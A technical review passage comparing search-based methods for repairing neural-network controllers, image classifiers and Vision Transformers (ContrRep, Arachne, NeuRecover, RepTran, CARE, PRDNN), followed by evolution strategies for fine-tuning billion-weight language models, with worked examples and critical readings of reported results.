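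The fitness is the share of tests that the altered controller passes, so bringing a failing run closer to safety does not raise the fitness unless that run passes. Differential evolution tries five candidates per suspect weight in each of 50 generations. Ten suspect weights therefore require 2,500 candidates and, at 100 tests per candidate, 250,000 simulated tests.

The faults in the experiment were artificial. Lyu and colleagues started with four controllers that passed all 100 tests. In each, they replaced ten randomly chosen weights with random values from the network's own range, and kept the altered controller if it passed fewer than 60 tests. They then built the suspect list themselves, always including the ten altered weights, either alone or with two or four healthy ones. The table gives the percentage of tests passed, averaged over ten searches.

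| Controller | Weights | Before repair | 10 suspects | 12 suspects | 14 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 3 layers of 15 units | 450 | 20 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 91.5 |
| Cruise control, 3 layers of 30 | 1,800 | 24 | 80.5 | 81.4 | 73.2 |
| Fuel control, 3 layers of 15 | 450 | 52 | 71.6 | 78.0 | 82.6 |
| Fuel control, 4 layers of 15 | 675 | 35 | 72.9 | 43.8 | 59.6 |

The weight totals cover only the connections between hidden layers. Every average improved, but none reached 100%. With ten suspect weights, the cruise controller with 1,800 weights did as well as the one with 450. The search changed only ten weights in each case, so the result is weak evidence of how well differential evolution would handle 1,800 variables. Lyu and colleagues attribute the weaker results on fuel control to its more complex plant.

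The limits on each weight probably also worsen the results, because they prevent the search from changing a weight's sign. The random replacement values could have either sign, so if a network's weights are spread evenly around zero, about half of the replacements have the wrong sign. The chance that all ten weights kept their signs is then about 1 in 1,000, so the original, fully working controller is almost certainly outside the search space, and the search has to find other values that compensate for the damage.

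This may explain why adding healthy weights to the list improved the results for the two smallest controllers, since extra weights give more ways to compensate. Lyu and colleagues instead suggest that a longer list brings a larger population and so more exploration. An experiment with a fixed population size could separate the two effects.

### Regressions

ContrRep's fitness function weights repaired and broken tests equally. In an example from Lyu and colleagues' slides on ContrRep, a candidate repairs two tests and breaks one, which raises the number of passes from four to five. ContrRep ranks this candidate above the original, whereas ISAR would reject it.

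The repairs broke fewer than 1% of previously passing tests for cruise control, but between 2% and 36% for fuel control. With 12 suspects, repairing the larger fuel controller fixed about 21 tests and broke about 12, which cancelled more than half of the gain. The slides' conclusion that the method keeps originally correct tests correct is therefore true only of cruise control. The figures for 14 suspects on the larger fuel controller are inconsistent, since the reported shares of repaired and broken tests imply a pass rate of 46%, not 59.6%.

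Lyu and colleagues leave for future work a version that avoids regressions. Adding ISAR's rule would be simple, because the search already runs every test on every candidate. It is unknown how many repairs would satisfy the rule.

### Skipping tests

The faster variant predicts the outcome of some tests from the original controller's robustness on them. It assumes that narrow passes and narrow failures are the easiest results to reverse.

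```
for each originally failing test, narrowest failure first:
    run it; if it still fails, stop and count the rest as failures
for each originally passing test, narrowest pass first:
    run it; if it still passes, stop and count the rest as passes
```

Suppose a suite has five tests and a candidate controller would produce the following results.

| Test | Original robustness | Candidate's true robustness | Treatment |
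|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.8 | run, passes |
| B | −2 | −0.4 | run, fails |
| C | −6 | −3 | skipped, counted as a failure |
| D | 1 | 0.6 | run, passes |
| E | 4 | −0.7 | skipped, counted as a pass |

The variant runs three tests and reports a pass rate of 60%, counting A, D and E as passes. The guess that E passes is wrong, so the true rate is 40%, the same as before the repair. The candidate has fixed one failure and introduced another, but the search would treat it as an improvement. The variant can also underestimate the pass rate. If the candidate had repaired C, the variant would have missed it, because it stopped at B.

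Lyu and colleagues judge the shortcut by the controllers it produces and do not report how many of its guesses were correct. In 11 of the 12 combinations of controller and suspect list, the shortcut led to a lower final pass rate than full testing. The median loss was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 22, on the larger fuel controller with ten suspects. In the remaining combination, the shortcut raised the pass rate from 80.5% to 83.3%. Lyu and colleagues found that the search with full testing had settled on candidates that repaired hard tests but left easy ones failing, while the shortcut favoured candidates that repaired the easy ones first.

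The effect on regressions was mixed. On the smaller fuel controller with 14 suspects, the share of broken tests rose from 2% to 20%, as one would expect if wrong guesses hid regressions, but on the larger controller it fell in all three settings.

The shortcut reduced the number of simulations by a factor of between 1.8 and 6.3. It saves least when the search is going well, because each repaired test leads to another run. The paper gives the number of tests but not the running time, which can be estimated from a later study of similar systems. *SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needed 312 seconds on average to run 100 tests. At that speed, 250,000 tests would take about nine days, and the shortcut's best case of about 40,000 would take a day and a half. ISAR's search took only 26 minutes with far more simulations per candidate, so the speed of the simulator matters far more here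 than the size of the network.

### Finding the suspects

Injected faults let researchers evaluate a repair method separately from the method that identifies suspect weights. They also guarantee that only a small set of weights is faulty. Poor training may instead leave slight errors across the whole network, and repairing a short list of weights might then not be enough. ContrRep's original experiment does not test this case or the effect of omitting some of the faulty weights from the list.

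Two follow-ups use real localisation methods to list suspect weights. SpectAcle records which weights most influence the network's commands in each run, and ranks weights as most suspicious if they are influential in failing runs but not in passing ones. One version gives more weight to moments just before the violation. Lyu and colleagues tested SpectAcle on 6,067 controllers, nearly all with one to five injected faults. They averaged the share of faulty weights found over all list lengths up to a fifth of the network. For one of the best versions, this share ranged from 15% to 61%, depending on the system and requirement, compared with 10% for random choice. Most of the listed weights were healthy, which is partly unavoidable when so few are faulty.

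They then applied ContrRep's search to 12 of these controllers. Eleven reached a pass rate of 100%, and the twelfth improved from 53% to 82%. However, for each controller they chose the shortest list that contained every faulty weight, which an engineer facing an unknown fault could not do.

The second method, Tactical, ranks whole units. In *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared eight criteria for deciding whether a unit was active before a violation. The best criterion was whether the unit's output rose by more than a set amount within 1.5 seconds. They passed all the weights of the most suspicious units to ContrRep, without using knowledge of the faults. Of the 18 controllers, twelve had one to three injected faults. The other six were poorly trained and had passed between 53% and 89% of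 their tests before repair. After repair, all 18 passed all 100 tests.

The six poorly trained controllers are the best evidence that ContrRep works on faults that nobody planted. The evidence that its repairs succeed because of localisation is weaker. On the larger controller for a steam condenser, Tactical's best criterion found faulty units no more often than random choice on average, yet all three repairs of that controller succeeded. Perhaps changing many other sets of weights would have worked equally well. Neither follow-up tests this by repairing randomly chosen units.

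All of these experiments evaluated the repaired controller on the same 100 tests that had guided the search, so a perfect score doesn't show how the controller would behave on new inputs. Work on hand-written controllers suggests that a repair can pass its tests without being correct. FlowRepair (Arrieta, Valle and Ali, ICST 2026) searches for changes to a controller's program instead of a network's weights. On 19 controllers with real bugs, it found plausible patches for 18 but valid ones for only 16. Its score is also more informative than a pass rate, because it improves when a patch makes a failure shorter, milder or later.

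### Correcting the commands and retraining

An earlier method, *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023), searches for better commands instead of better weights. It takes a run that violated the requirement, finds when the violation began and ended, and then searches for a patch, a stretch of replacement commands that would have kept the run safe. Six numbers describe the patch: its start, its end and four points that determine its shape. A genetic algorithm tries to increase robustness while keeping the patch short and close to the original commands. If the patched run still contains a violation, the procedure repeats.

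The repaired run provides the missing labels because it pairs each state with a command that led to a safe outcome. Ordinary gradient-based training then teaches the network to reproduce these commands. AutoRepair thus uses search only for the part of the chain rule above that involves the plant, and backpropagation for the part that involves the network. It needs only a simulator, whereas the planner-based imitation methods tried on the underwater vehicle need equations of motion.

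The search usually finds several patches, of which the safer ones make larger changes. Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one: the patch that only just meets the requirement, the patch whose commands stay closest to the original ones, and a random patch that meets the requirement. They used 10,000 runs for retraining and 1,000 new runs for testing. The controllers had faults from ordinary training rather than injected ones. The table gives the percentage of safe test runs.

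| Controller | Before | Just meets it | Closest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 3 layers of 10 units | 97.4 | 76.0 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Cruise control, 3 layers of 30 | 84.1 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 72.3 |
| Fuel control, 3 layers of 15 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| Fuel control, 3 layers of 30 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| Water tank, 3 layers of 5 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 92.5 |
| Water tank, 3 layers of 15 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 |

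Each rule made two of the six controllers less safe. The worst case fell by 21 points, even though every patch in the retraining data had made its own run safe. Retraining rewards the network for matching commands, and small mismatches can accumulate over a run. The search also chooses each patch using information about how the rest of that run will unfold. The network receives only the present state, so it cannot follow two patches that require different commands in the same state.

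These failures are easy to detect, however. An engineer who tried all three rules and kept the controller with the highest safety rate on the 10,000 retraining runs would also have picked the best controller on the new runs for all six systems. The gains would have been 0.4 to 14.2 points.

Finding the patches took between 14 hours and almost 12 days of computing per controller, depending mainly on the number of unsafe runs. ContrRep's computing time does not depend on that number, but the method must simulate the whole test suite for every candidate. The two methods have not been tested on the same faults and requirements, so their success rates are not comparable.

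Searching for commands and retraining is more promising when the network is large and a brief correction would make each failing run safe, because the search involves only six numbers whatever the network's size, and gradients adjust the weights. It requires the original training data and a simulator that lets engineers override the controller. Searching the weights makes more sense when engineers have a short list of suspect weights, or when retraining keeps disturbing behaviour that already worked. This method scores the controller that engineers would deploy, so it can reject a harmful change before adopting it, provided that the score penalises regressions.

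## Repairing image classifiers and small Transformers by changing a few suspect weights

Five years before ContrRep, *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) repaired image classifiers by changing a short list of suspect weights. Its method, Arachne, first uses fault localisation to pick the weights that seem most responsible for some misclassified images, then uses a particle swarm to search for new values for those weights alone. One of the paper's networks sorts small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, such as cat and dog. Its last layer has 40,960 connections, and Arachne typically changes about five of them.

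### How Arachne works

Arachne considers only the weights that feed the output layer. Let w_ij be the weight from unit i to output j, and let o_i be the output of unit i on a misclassified image. Each weight gets two scores:

- gradient loss: ∂L/∂w_ij, the rate at which the loss on the misclassified images changes with the weight
- forward impact: o_i · w_ij, the amount that the weight currently contributes to output j

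Arachne keeps the weights with the largest gradient loss, 20 for each misclassified image, and then discards any weight that another candidate beats on both scores. If three weights score (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5), it discards the third because the second is higher on both. The first score, gradient loss, is a derivative, so Arachne avoids gradients only in its second step.

In that step, a swarm of 100 particles searches for up to 100 iterations. The fitness has one term for the misclassified images and one for a sample of images that the network already labels correctly:

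fitness = (N_patched + 1) / (L_neg + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (L_pos + 1)

N_patched is the number of misclassified images that the candidate corrects, and N_intact is the number of correctly classified images that stay correct. L_neg and L_pos are the losses on the originally misclassified and originally correct images, included so that the search also rewards improvements too small to change any label.

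Sohn and colleagues used 200 correctly classified images and one or five misclassified ones. If the average loss is 2 on the misclassified images and 0.1 on the correct ones, repairing one image adds 0.33 to the fitness and breaking one subtracts 0.91, ignoring any change in the losses. This discourages repairs that break other images, but only when there are few misclassified images. With 1,000 of them, a candidate could break all 200 correct images and still raise its fitness by repairing 600 misclassified ones.

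Sohn and colleagues first tested Arachne on networks they had deliberately undertrained. Given a single misclassified image, it succeeded in 20% of runs on fashion items, 63% on German traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10. The same search over randomly chosen weights never succeeded. They then gave Arachne five examples of the most common CIFAR-10 error, labelling a cat as a dog. The patches removed 27.5% of all such errors in the training set and 21.3% in the test set, so the repairs carried over to images the search had not used.

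The table shows the side effects on the 10,000 test images, next to those of ordinary gradient-based retraining on the same few images.

| | Cats repaired | All images repaired | All images broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 90 | 106 | 98 |
| Retraining | 200 | 549 | 452 |

Arachne broke almost none of its 200 protected images, but it made the network misclassify about 1.4% of the test images it had previously classified correctly. Half of these were images of dogs, so the patch had largely moved the boundary between cats and dogs. Arachne broke 1.1 images for each cat it repaired, while retraining broke 2.3, which supports the description of Arachne as more focused. But retraining also repaired many images of other classes, and it increased the network's total correct answers by 97, compared with 8 for Arachne. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that their retraining baseline was simple.

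A revised version of *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) replaces the swarm with differential evolution. It also divides each weight's score on misclassified images by one plus its score on correctly classified images, to avoid changing weights that matter for both. Adding one prevents division by zero but weakens the correction. If a weight's gradient is 0.02 on both sets, its ratio is 0.0196, close to the 0.02 it would have if it had no effect on correctly classified images. On average, the revised method's patches fixed 61.3% of unseen cases of the targeted error, compared with 10.2% for Apricot, a repair method that includes retraining.

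### Limiting regressions

*NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) uses the network's training history to choose weights that are safer to change. It compares the finished network with its state before the last pass through the training data to find which images the network newly gets wrong and which it newly gets right. It then selects weights that changed substantially and strongly affect the newly wrong images, but leaves out those that strongly affect the newly right ones. As in Arachne, measuring these effects requires gradients.

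NeuRecover's fitness function uses the shares of images repaired and kept intact, whereas Arachne's uses counts. This had the largest effect of the changes Tokui and colleagues made to the algorithm, not counting the use of training history. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a 16-layer network, it cut the share of correctly classified images that the repair broke from 18.7% to 4.1%, but also the share of errors repaired from 37.5% to 16.7%.

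They then tried each method on the same kind of network, to repair its misclassification of cat images. They wrote their own version of Arachne because its code was not public.

| | Misclassified cats repaired | Correct images broken | Change in overall accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 4.6% | 0.5% | +0.3 |
| Arachne | 33.2% | 3.7% | −1.0 |
| Retraining | 17.3% | 4.9% | +1.2 |

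NeuRecover repaired about 16 cat images and broke 40 images, while Arachne repaired about 113 and broke 301. The two methods broke nearly the same number of images per repaired cat image, and NeuRecover caused fewer regressions here mainly because it changed less. NeuRecover's advantage per repair was clearer on most of the other five networks in the test. Retraining broke nearly seven images per repaired cat image, but it repaired enough images in other classes to reach the highest accuracy.

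When repairs to all images counted, not just those of cats, retraining reached higher accuracy than NeuRecover in all nine combinations of network and dataset trained for ten passes. But in six of the nine, NeuRecover caused fewer correctly classified images to become misclassified.

### Allowing no regressions at all

Some industrial customers expect an update to break nothing, as they would with conventional software. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to meet this demand at Fujitsu with a simplified NeuRecover that needs no training history. The network sorts images of cars into seven classes. In one setting, a candidate repair gets a fitness of zero if it misclassifies any of 500 sampled images that the original network classified correctly.

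They tried 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs each. Completely preventing regressions in both the training and test images left very few repairs, "e.g., 0 or 1", and in some cases the search returned almost the original weights. The scoring rule probably contributes to this, because a particle that breaks even one image scores zero however many it repairs. Half of the particles start at the original weights, which break nothing, so the best points the swarm has found are close to those weights.

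The downside of preventing regressions also depended on the kind of failure. For partly hidden cars, no combination of settings prevented every regression, which Nakagawa and colleagues suggest is because objects can hide a car in so many ways. For a group of front and rear views, they avoided regressions without the zero rule by giving correct images six times the weight of failures, but accuracy improved only slightly. ISAR's equally strict rule had little downside for the underwater vehicle, probably because all the failures were of one kind and a single change to the weights could fix many of them.

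As with ISAR's sampled starts, a candidate that breaks none of 500 random images may still break others. Regressions increased when Nakagawa and colleagues doubled the sample to 1,000 without the zero rule, although a larger sample should help. Their fitness uses the share of sampled images that stay correct, so doubling the sample halved the penalty for each broken image from 0.012 to 0.006, while the reward for a repair stayed the same.

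### RepTran: a few hundred weights in a Transformer

*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) extends Arachne's method to the Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The method is tested on a Vision Transformer, which classifies images and has about 86 million weights in 12 blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which combines information from different parts of the image, and a feed-forward network, which processes each part separately. RepTran searches only the feed-forward network of the last block, which has 3,072 intermediate units and 4.7 million connections. It usually changes 472 of those connections.

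To rank the connections, RepTran first scores each intermediate unit by multiplying two quantities, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- the unit's average output on the misclassified images
- the difference between correct and misclassified images in how much the unit's output varies, alone and together with the other units

It then multiplies each connection's gradient loss and forward impact, both taken from Arachne, by the score of the connection's unit. It averages the two results and selects the highest-ranked connections.

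The second quantity is hard to estimate because it requires computing over 4.7 million covariances, one for each pair of units, from between 14 and 56 misclassified images. RepTran adds up the absolute values of these covariances, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling. When Ishimoto and colleagues removed this quantity from the score, repair rates did not change significantly.

Differential evolution then searches for up to 50 generations, stopping early if ten pass without improvement. The fitness is

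fitness = average of S over correct images + α · average of S over misclassified images

where S is 1 for a correct label and 1/(1 + loss) for a wrong one. Ishimoto and colleagues set α to 10.

The 18 repair tasks use two datasets, one with 100 classes and the other with 200. Some tasks target confusion between two classes, and the others target images wrongly put into one class or wrongly left out of it. The percentages below are averages over the 18 tasks, measured on test images that the search had not used. The last two columns convert them into numbers of images per task.

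| | Weights searched | Target errors repaired | Correct images broken | Images repaired | Images broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% | 15 | 134 |
| Random choice | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% | 2 | 15 |
| Arachne | 11 | 17.1% | 0.2% | 3 | 13 |
| Random choice | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0 | 0 |

RepTran repairs far more of the target errors than Arachne and takes less time, 476 seconds against 621. Ishimoto and colleagues call its trade-off between repairs and breakages reasonable because it breaks at most 5.7% of correct images and repairs up to 95.2% of target errors. However, there are around 9,000 correct images and at most a few dozen target errors. In the task with the 5.7% break rate, RepTran repaired about 12 images and broke nearly 500. Across all tasks, it broke about nine images for each target error repaired, while Arachne broke about four. The repairs may also have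 fixed some errors outside the target set, but the paper does not report the network's overall accuracy after repair.

The fitness formula helps explain these regressions. With 30 misclassified images and 9,100 correct ones, about the number available in the smaller dataset, correcting one error counts as much as keeping 3,000 correct images when α is 10, and still as much as keeping 300 when α is 1. This may be why repair and break rates hardly changed when Ishimoto and colleagues varied α between 1 and 10.

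Most of RepTran's advantage over Arachne comes from searching more weights. Ishimoto and colleagues modified Arachne to select any number of weights, and from 236 weights upwards the two methods were nearly tied. With 11 weights each, RepTran was ahead. The modified Arachne usually chose different weights from RepTran, with a median overlap of only 13% of all the weights selected by either method. Many different sets of weights can therefore repair the same error, so the selected weights are not necessarily its cause. But localisation still matters, because a random set of the same size repaired only 8.3% of errors. It appears to find weights that influence the output enough to be useful for a repair.

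### Repairing aircraft collision-avoidance networks

*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents CARE, a method for repairing networks that violate a stated rule, rather than networks that mislabel particular images. CARE applies to safety rules, unfair treatment of groups and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network and activates with a small pattern in the input.

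CARE locates neurons (units) by experiment. It fixes the output of one neuron at a value β, runs the network on many sampled inputs and averages a measure y of the unwanted behaviour:

causal attribution = E[y | do(x = β)]

The notation do(x = β) means that the program sets the neuron x to β regardless of its inputs. CARE repeats this for every hidden neuron and selects the most influential 10%. This takes no derivatives, so CARE is gradient-free in both steps, unlike Arachne, NeuRecover and RepTran. A swarm of 20 particles then changes the selected neurons' weights to minimise

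(1 − α) · rate of unwanted behaviour + α · (1 − accuracy)

The paper states that every particle starts at the original weights with zero velocity. Such particles would never move under the swarm's update rule, so the program must add some initial randomness.

The safety tests use ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five sensor readings, chooses among five advisories and has about 13,300 weights. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 violating inputs for each of three networks that violate a safety rule. The table shows the percentage of violations of the same rule that were removed when the swarm searched different sets of neurons.

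| Network | CARE's selection | Largest gradients | Random selection | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2,9 | 99.4 | 0.04 | 2.1 | 57.1 |
| N3,3 | 100 | 92.5 | 64.4 | 74.9 |
| N1,9 | 99.99 | 14.5 | 6.6 | 90.7 |

CARE's selection worked best on all three networks. Searching all the neurons for the same length of time came second on two of them, so on those two, missing the right neurons did more harm than including thousands of unnecessary weights.

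CARE reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from over 98% to below 1% in three image classifiers. Sun and colleagues measured this with triggers they reconstructed from the networks. These triggers don't exactly match the attacker's, so the result doesn't directly measure how well the repair blocks the original ones.

### Solvers and guarantees

On ACAS Xu, Sun and colleagues compared CARE with PRDNN, the method of *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which finds new weights by solving a linear program. With ReLU units, the network's output for a given input is a linear function of any one layer's weights, provided that no unit switches on or off. PRDNN ensures this by keeping two copies of the weights. One copy determines which units are on, the other computes their values, and the repair changes only the second. If a is the score of the required label and b the score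 of another, a change Δ to the layer's weights must satisfy

a + (∂a/∂w) · Δ > b + (∂b/∂w) · Δ

for every such pair and every input in the repair set. A solver then either finds a Δ that satisfies all these inequalities or proves that none exists for that layer. For networks made of linear pieces, PRDNN can also reduce a requirement on infinitely many inputs to one on finitely many points.

| ACAS Xu, average of three networks | Violations removed | Correct behaviour lost |
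|---|---|---|
| CARE | 99.6% | 0.15% |
| PRDNN | 97.4% | 0.01% |

CARE removed more violations and PRDNN did less damage, but the differences are small and the comparison comes from CARE's developers. PRDNN's guarantee covers only the inputs in its specification, so other inputs may still cause violations. CARE offers no guarantee for inputs it has not tested. Sun and colleagues write that ACAS Xu must satisfy its safety rules strictly, yet they count a network as repaired once its violation rate falls below a chosen threshold. The repaired N2,9 still violated its rule on 65 of the 10,000 inputs.

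Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, aim to correct a network's violation of one safety rule while keeping it compliant with many others. They start from ART, which uses gradient-based training on a loss computed over whole regions of inputs, and they limit how far the weights may move. Their solver then checks whether the rule holds, reusing the steps of its proof for the earlier network. When a rule holds both before and after the change, this reuse can make the check several orders of magnitude faster. They report that their repairs preserve more safety properties than earlier methods. Reusing proofs could also shorten ISAR's second verification pass.

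CARE does much worse on larger networks with a harder requirement. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compared methods for stopping small changes to an image's pixels from changing its label. CARE succeeded for 2% to 11% of the CIFAR-10 images on a 19-layer network, and for none on an 18-layer network of another design. PRDNN succeeded for every image in sets of up to 200, but the paper lists no result for it on sets of 500 or 1,000. TRADES, a gradient-based training method, succeeded for at least 93.5% of images at every set size.

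Guaranteed repair of Transformers has so far focused on layers near the output. *WARP* (2026) explains that the last layer can be a poor choice for language classifiers because, with only two classes, it has few weights, and these soon cannot satisfy all the constraints that a growing repair set imposes. WARP therefore repairs the layer before it, which has many more weights.

### Whether these repairs needed gradient-free search

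Misclassification has a standard differentiable loss, and Arachne, NeuRecover and RepTran all use its gradient to choose which weights to change. They could also have used that gradient to change the weights. Ishimoto and colleagues come closest to testing this alternative by comparing RepTran with PRoViT, a repair method for Vision Transformers. They applied PRoViT's three variants to the same feed-forward network that RepTran searches. The table gives average differences from RepTran's results.

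| PRoViT variant | Target errors repaired | Correct images broken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | +1% | +22% | +90% |
| Fine-tuning by gradients | +10% | +20% | −84% |
| Brief fine-tuning, then linear program | +5% | −20% | +51% |

The linear program alone ran out of time on five of the nine tasks with 200 classes. Fine-tuning repaired more unseen errors than RepTran on 15 of the 18 tasks, and took at most 3% as long on 17. Ishimoto and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's speed and higher break rate to overfitting the repair set. But two tasks account for most of the difference in break rates, and fine-tuning broke fewer images than RepTran on ten of the 18. On these results, gradient descent is the better default for this kind of error.

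None of these studies ran gradient descent on only the few weights that localisation had selected, although an engineer could compute the gradient for all the weights and apply it to just 472 of them. Fine-tuning changed the whole feed-forward network, and the earlier retraining baselines changed far more weights than Arachne did. So it is unclear whether the search methods made more focused changes because of the search itself or because they left most weights alone.

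Direct search is more useful when the engineer cares about something the loss does not measure, such as the number of regressions, the violation rate of a safety rule or a ban on breaking particular images. The engineer can change the search score to include it without working out a differentiable substitute. CARE's version also needs only to set neuron values and weights and run the network, so it works where backpropagation is unavailable. In every case, the patch is a short list of new weights that engineers can easily store and reverse.

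## Fine-tuning whole language models with evolution strategies

RepTran searched 472 of an image classifier's 86 million weights. Evolution strategies (ES) perturb every weight at once. In September 2025, Qiu and colleagues used ES to fine-tune complete language models with billions of weights, which means training the finished models further on particular tasks. The final version of their paper, *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The tasks were reasoning puzzles and mathematics rather than safety, but the reward was a single number for a whole answer, and many safety judgements take the same form.

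### From millions of weights to billions

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues made ES practical for deep networks, mainly by spreading it over many processors. Each processor tests its own perturbation and sends the others only a score. The others can recreate the perturbation because they have its random seed, a number that starts a random number generator and always produces the same noise. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on 18. ES beat the published results of A3C, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, on 23 of 51 Atari games and did worse on the other 28.

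Later that year, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) at Uber examined the method in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a network of 3.27 million weights to read handwritten digits, a task where backpropagation can compute the true gradient for comparison. They used 10,000 perturbations per update, as in the code that Salimans and colleagues had released. The resulting estimate had a correlation of only 3.9% with the true gradient, but the network still reached 96.99% accuracy after 2,000 updates, compared with 98.69% for ordinary gradient descent.

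*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) moved further from gradients by using a genetic algorithm, which copies and perturbs the best networks in a population without averaging them. With 1,000 networks per generation, it trained networks with over 4 million weights to play Atari games. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that walking controllers with 167,000 weights trained by ES withstood random weight changes better than equally good controllers trained by a genetic algorithm or a policy gradient method. The smoothed objective in ES favors broad optima, which would explain this robustness.

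Most attempts to apply evolutionary search to language models first reduced the number of weights to search. Qiu and colleagues list several examples, including one that searched 325 weights in a model's last layer and another that searched up to 1,600 weights in small add-on modules. They call their work the first successful use of ES on all the weights of a billion-weight model. That claim depends on how ES is defined, because MeZO had already perturbed every weight of a 13-billion-weight model in 2023, using one mirrored pair of perturbations per step. Qiu and colleagues used a larger population and showed that the method could compete with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

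### The implementation

Their algorithm is a simplified version of the ES loop from 2017, rearranged to save memory.

```
θ ← pretrained weights
repeat:
    draw N random seeds s_1 … s_N
    for each seed s_i:
        for each layer:  regenerate its noise ε from s_i;  add σε
        answer the training problems;  R_i ← average reward
        for each layer:  regenerate the same ε;  subtract σε
    Z_i ← (R_i − mean of all R) / (standard deviation of all R)
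    for each seed s_i, for each layer:
        regenerate ε;  add (α/N)·Z_i·ε
```

The noise for one perturbation of a model with 3 billion weights consists of 3 billion random numbers. Storing them at two bytes each would take 6 gigabytes, and storing 30 perturbations would take 180 gigabytes. The program instead stores 30 seeds and regenerates the noise from them whenever it needs it.

The method also avoids making a second copy of the model by adding noise to the weights in place, one layer at a time. The only extra memory it needs is a temporary block the size of one layer. After scoring the perturbed model, it regenerates the same noise from its random seed and subtracts it, which restores the original weights apart from rounding errors. It also applies the final update in place, layer by layer and seed by seed. Malladi and colleagues had already used seeds to perturb and restore a language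 model in place. Training by backpropagation needs much more memory because it has to store a gradient for every weight, intermediate results from the forward pass, and usually the optimiser's running averages.

Seeds also make the whole change to a model easy to record. Such and colleagues stored a network of over 4 million weights in a few thousand bytes, as a list of the seeds that produced it. For an ES run with 500 updates and 30 perturbations per update, the full record consists of the original model, the settings and 15,000 seed-score pairs. An engineer could use this record to replay the updates, or subtract them to undo the change.

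Each perturbed model answers problems using greedy decoding, which means it always picks the most probable next token. Language models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the same weights can give a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, so any difference between two models' scores comes from their weights.

The last change is to convert the rewards into z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each reward lies above or below the average for that update. The z-scores have the same mean and spread in every update, so the same learning rate can work for tasks whose rewards have different scales. Qiu and colleagues also include the factor 1/σ from the usual formula in the learning rate α. To test the basic method alone, they leave out several refinements that Salimans and colleagues used, including mirrored pairs of perturbations,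 reward ranking and the Adam optimiser.

The program restarts the random number generator from the same seed at every layer, so parts of the noise repeat from one layer to the next, although the theory assumes independent noise. In preliminary experiments, fully independent noise did not perform significantly differently.

### One update with four perturbations

Suppose four perturbed copies of a model each attempt 200 problems, and each copy's reward is the share it solves. The table shows two of the model's weights, w₁ and w₂.

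| Copy | Noise on w₁ | Noise on w₂ | Problems solved | Reward | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 6 | 0.03 | −1.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 18 | 0.09 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 22 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 34 | 0.17 | 1.4 |

The average reward is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the first copy's z-score is (0.03 − 0.10)/0.05 = −1.4. With σ = 0.001, that copy had w₁ raised by 0.0005 and w₂ lowered by 0.001.

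To update w₁, the program multiplies each copy's noise by its z-score and averages the results:

(−1.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.2 − 1.4 × 0.9) / 4 = −0.42

With a learning rate of 0.0005, w₁ falls by 0.00021, mainly because the best copy had a lower w₁ and the worst copy a higher one. The same calculation for w₂ gives 0.5, so w₂ rises by 0.00025. The program does this for every weight in the model, using the same four z-scores.

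With so few copies, most of each change is due to chance. Copy 4 may have done well because of some of its billions of other weights, in which case moving w₁ towards copy 4's value is useless but usually harmless. Over many updates, the useless movements tend to cancel out while the useful ones add up.

Z-scores also discard the size of the differences. If the four copies had solved 13, 19, 21 and 27 problems, the spread would be half as wide but the update would be identical. If all four had solved the same number, the standard deviation would be zero and there would be nothing to learn from.

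### A population of 30

Qiu and colleagues use a population of 30 in most of their experiments. They point out that this is small, since earlier ES work used 10,000 or more for networks of a few million weights. For a smooth score and small perturbations, the correlation between an ES estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(N/d), where N is the number of perturbations and d the number of weights. This gives 5.5% for the digit-reading network, not far from the 3.9% that Zhang and colleagues measured. For 30 perturbations and 3 billion weights, it gives 0.01%.

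The resulting weight changes look mostly random. After fine-tuning on an arithmetic task, Qiu and colleagues compared the sizes of the changes with those from a random walk and found very little difference for most models, even though accuracy had risen sharply. They suggest that language models may have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a model can learn a new task by changing its weights along relatively few directions, but they leave this for future work.

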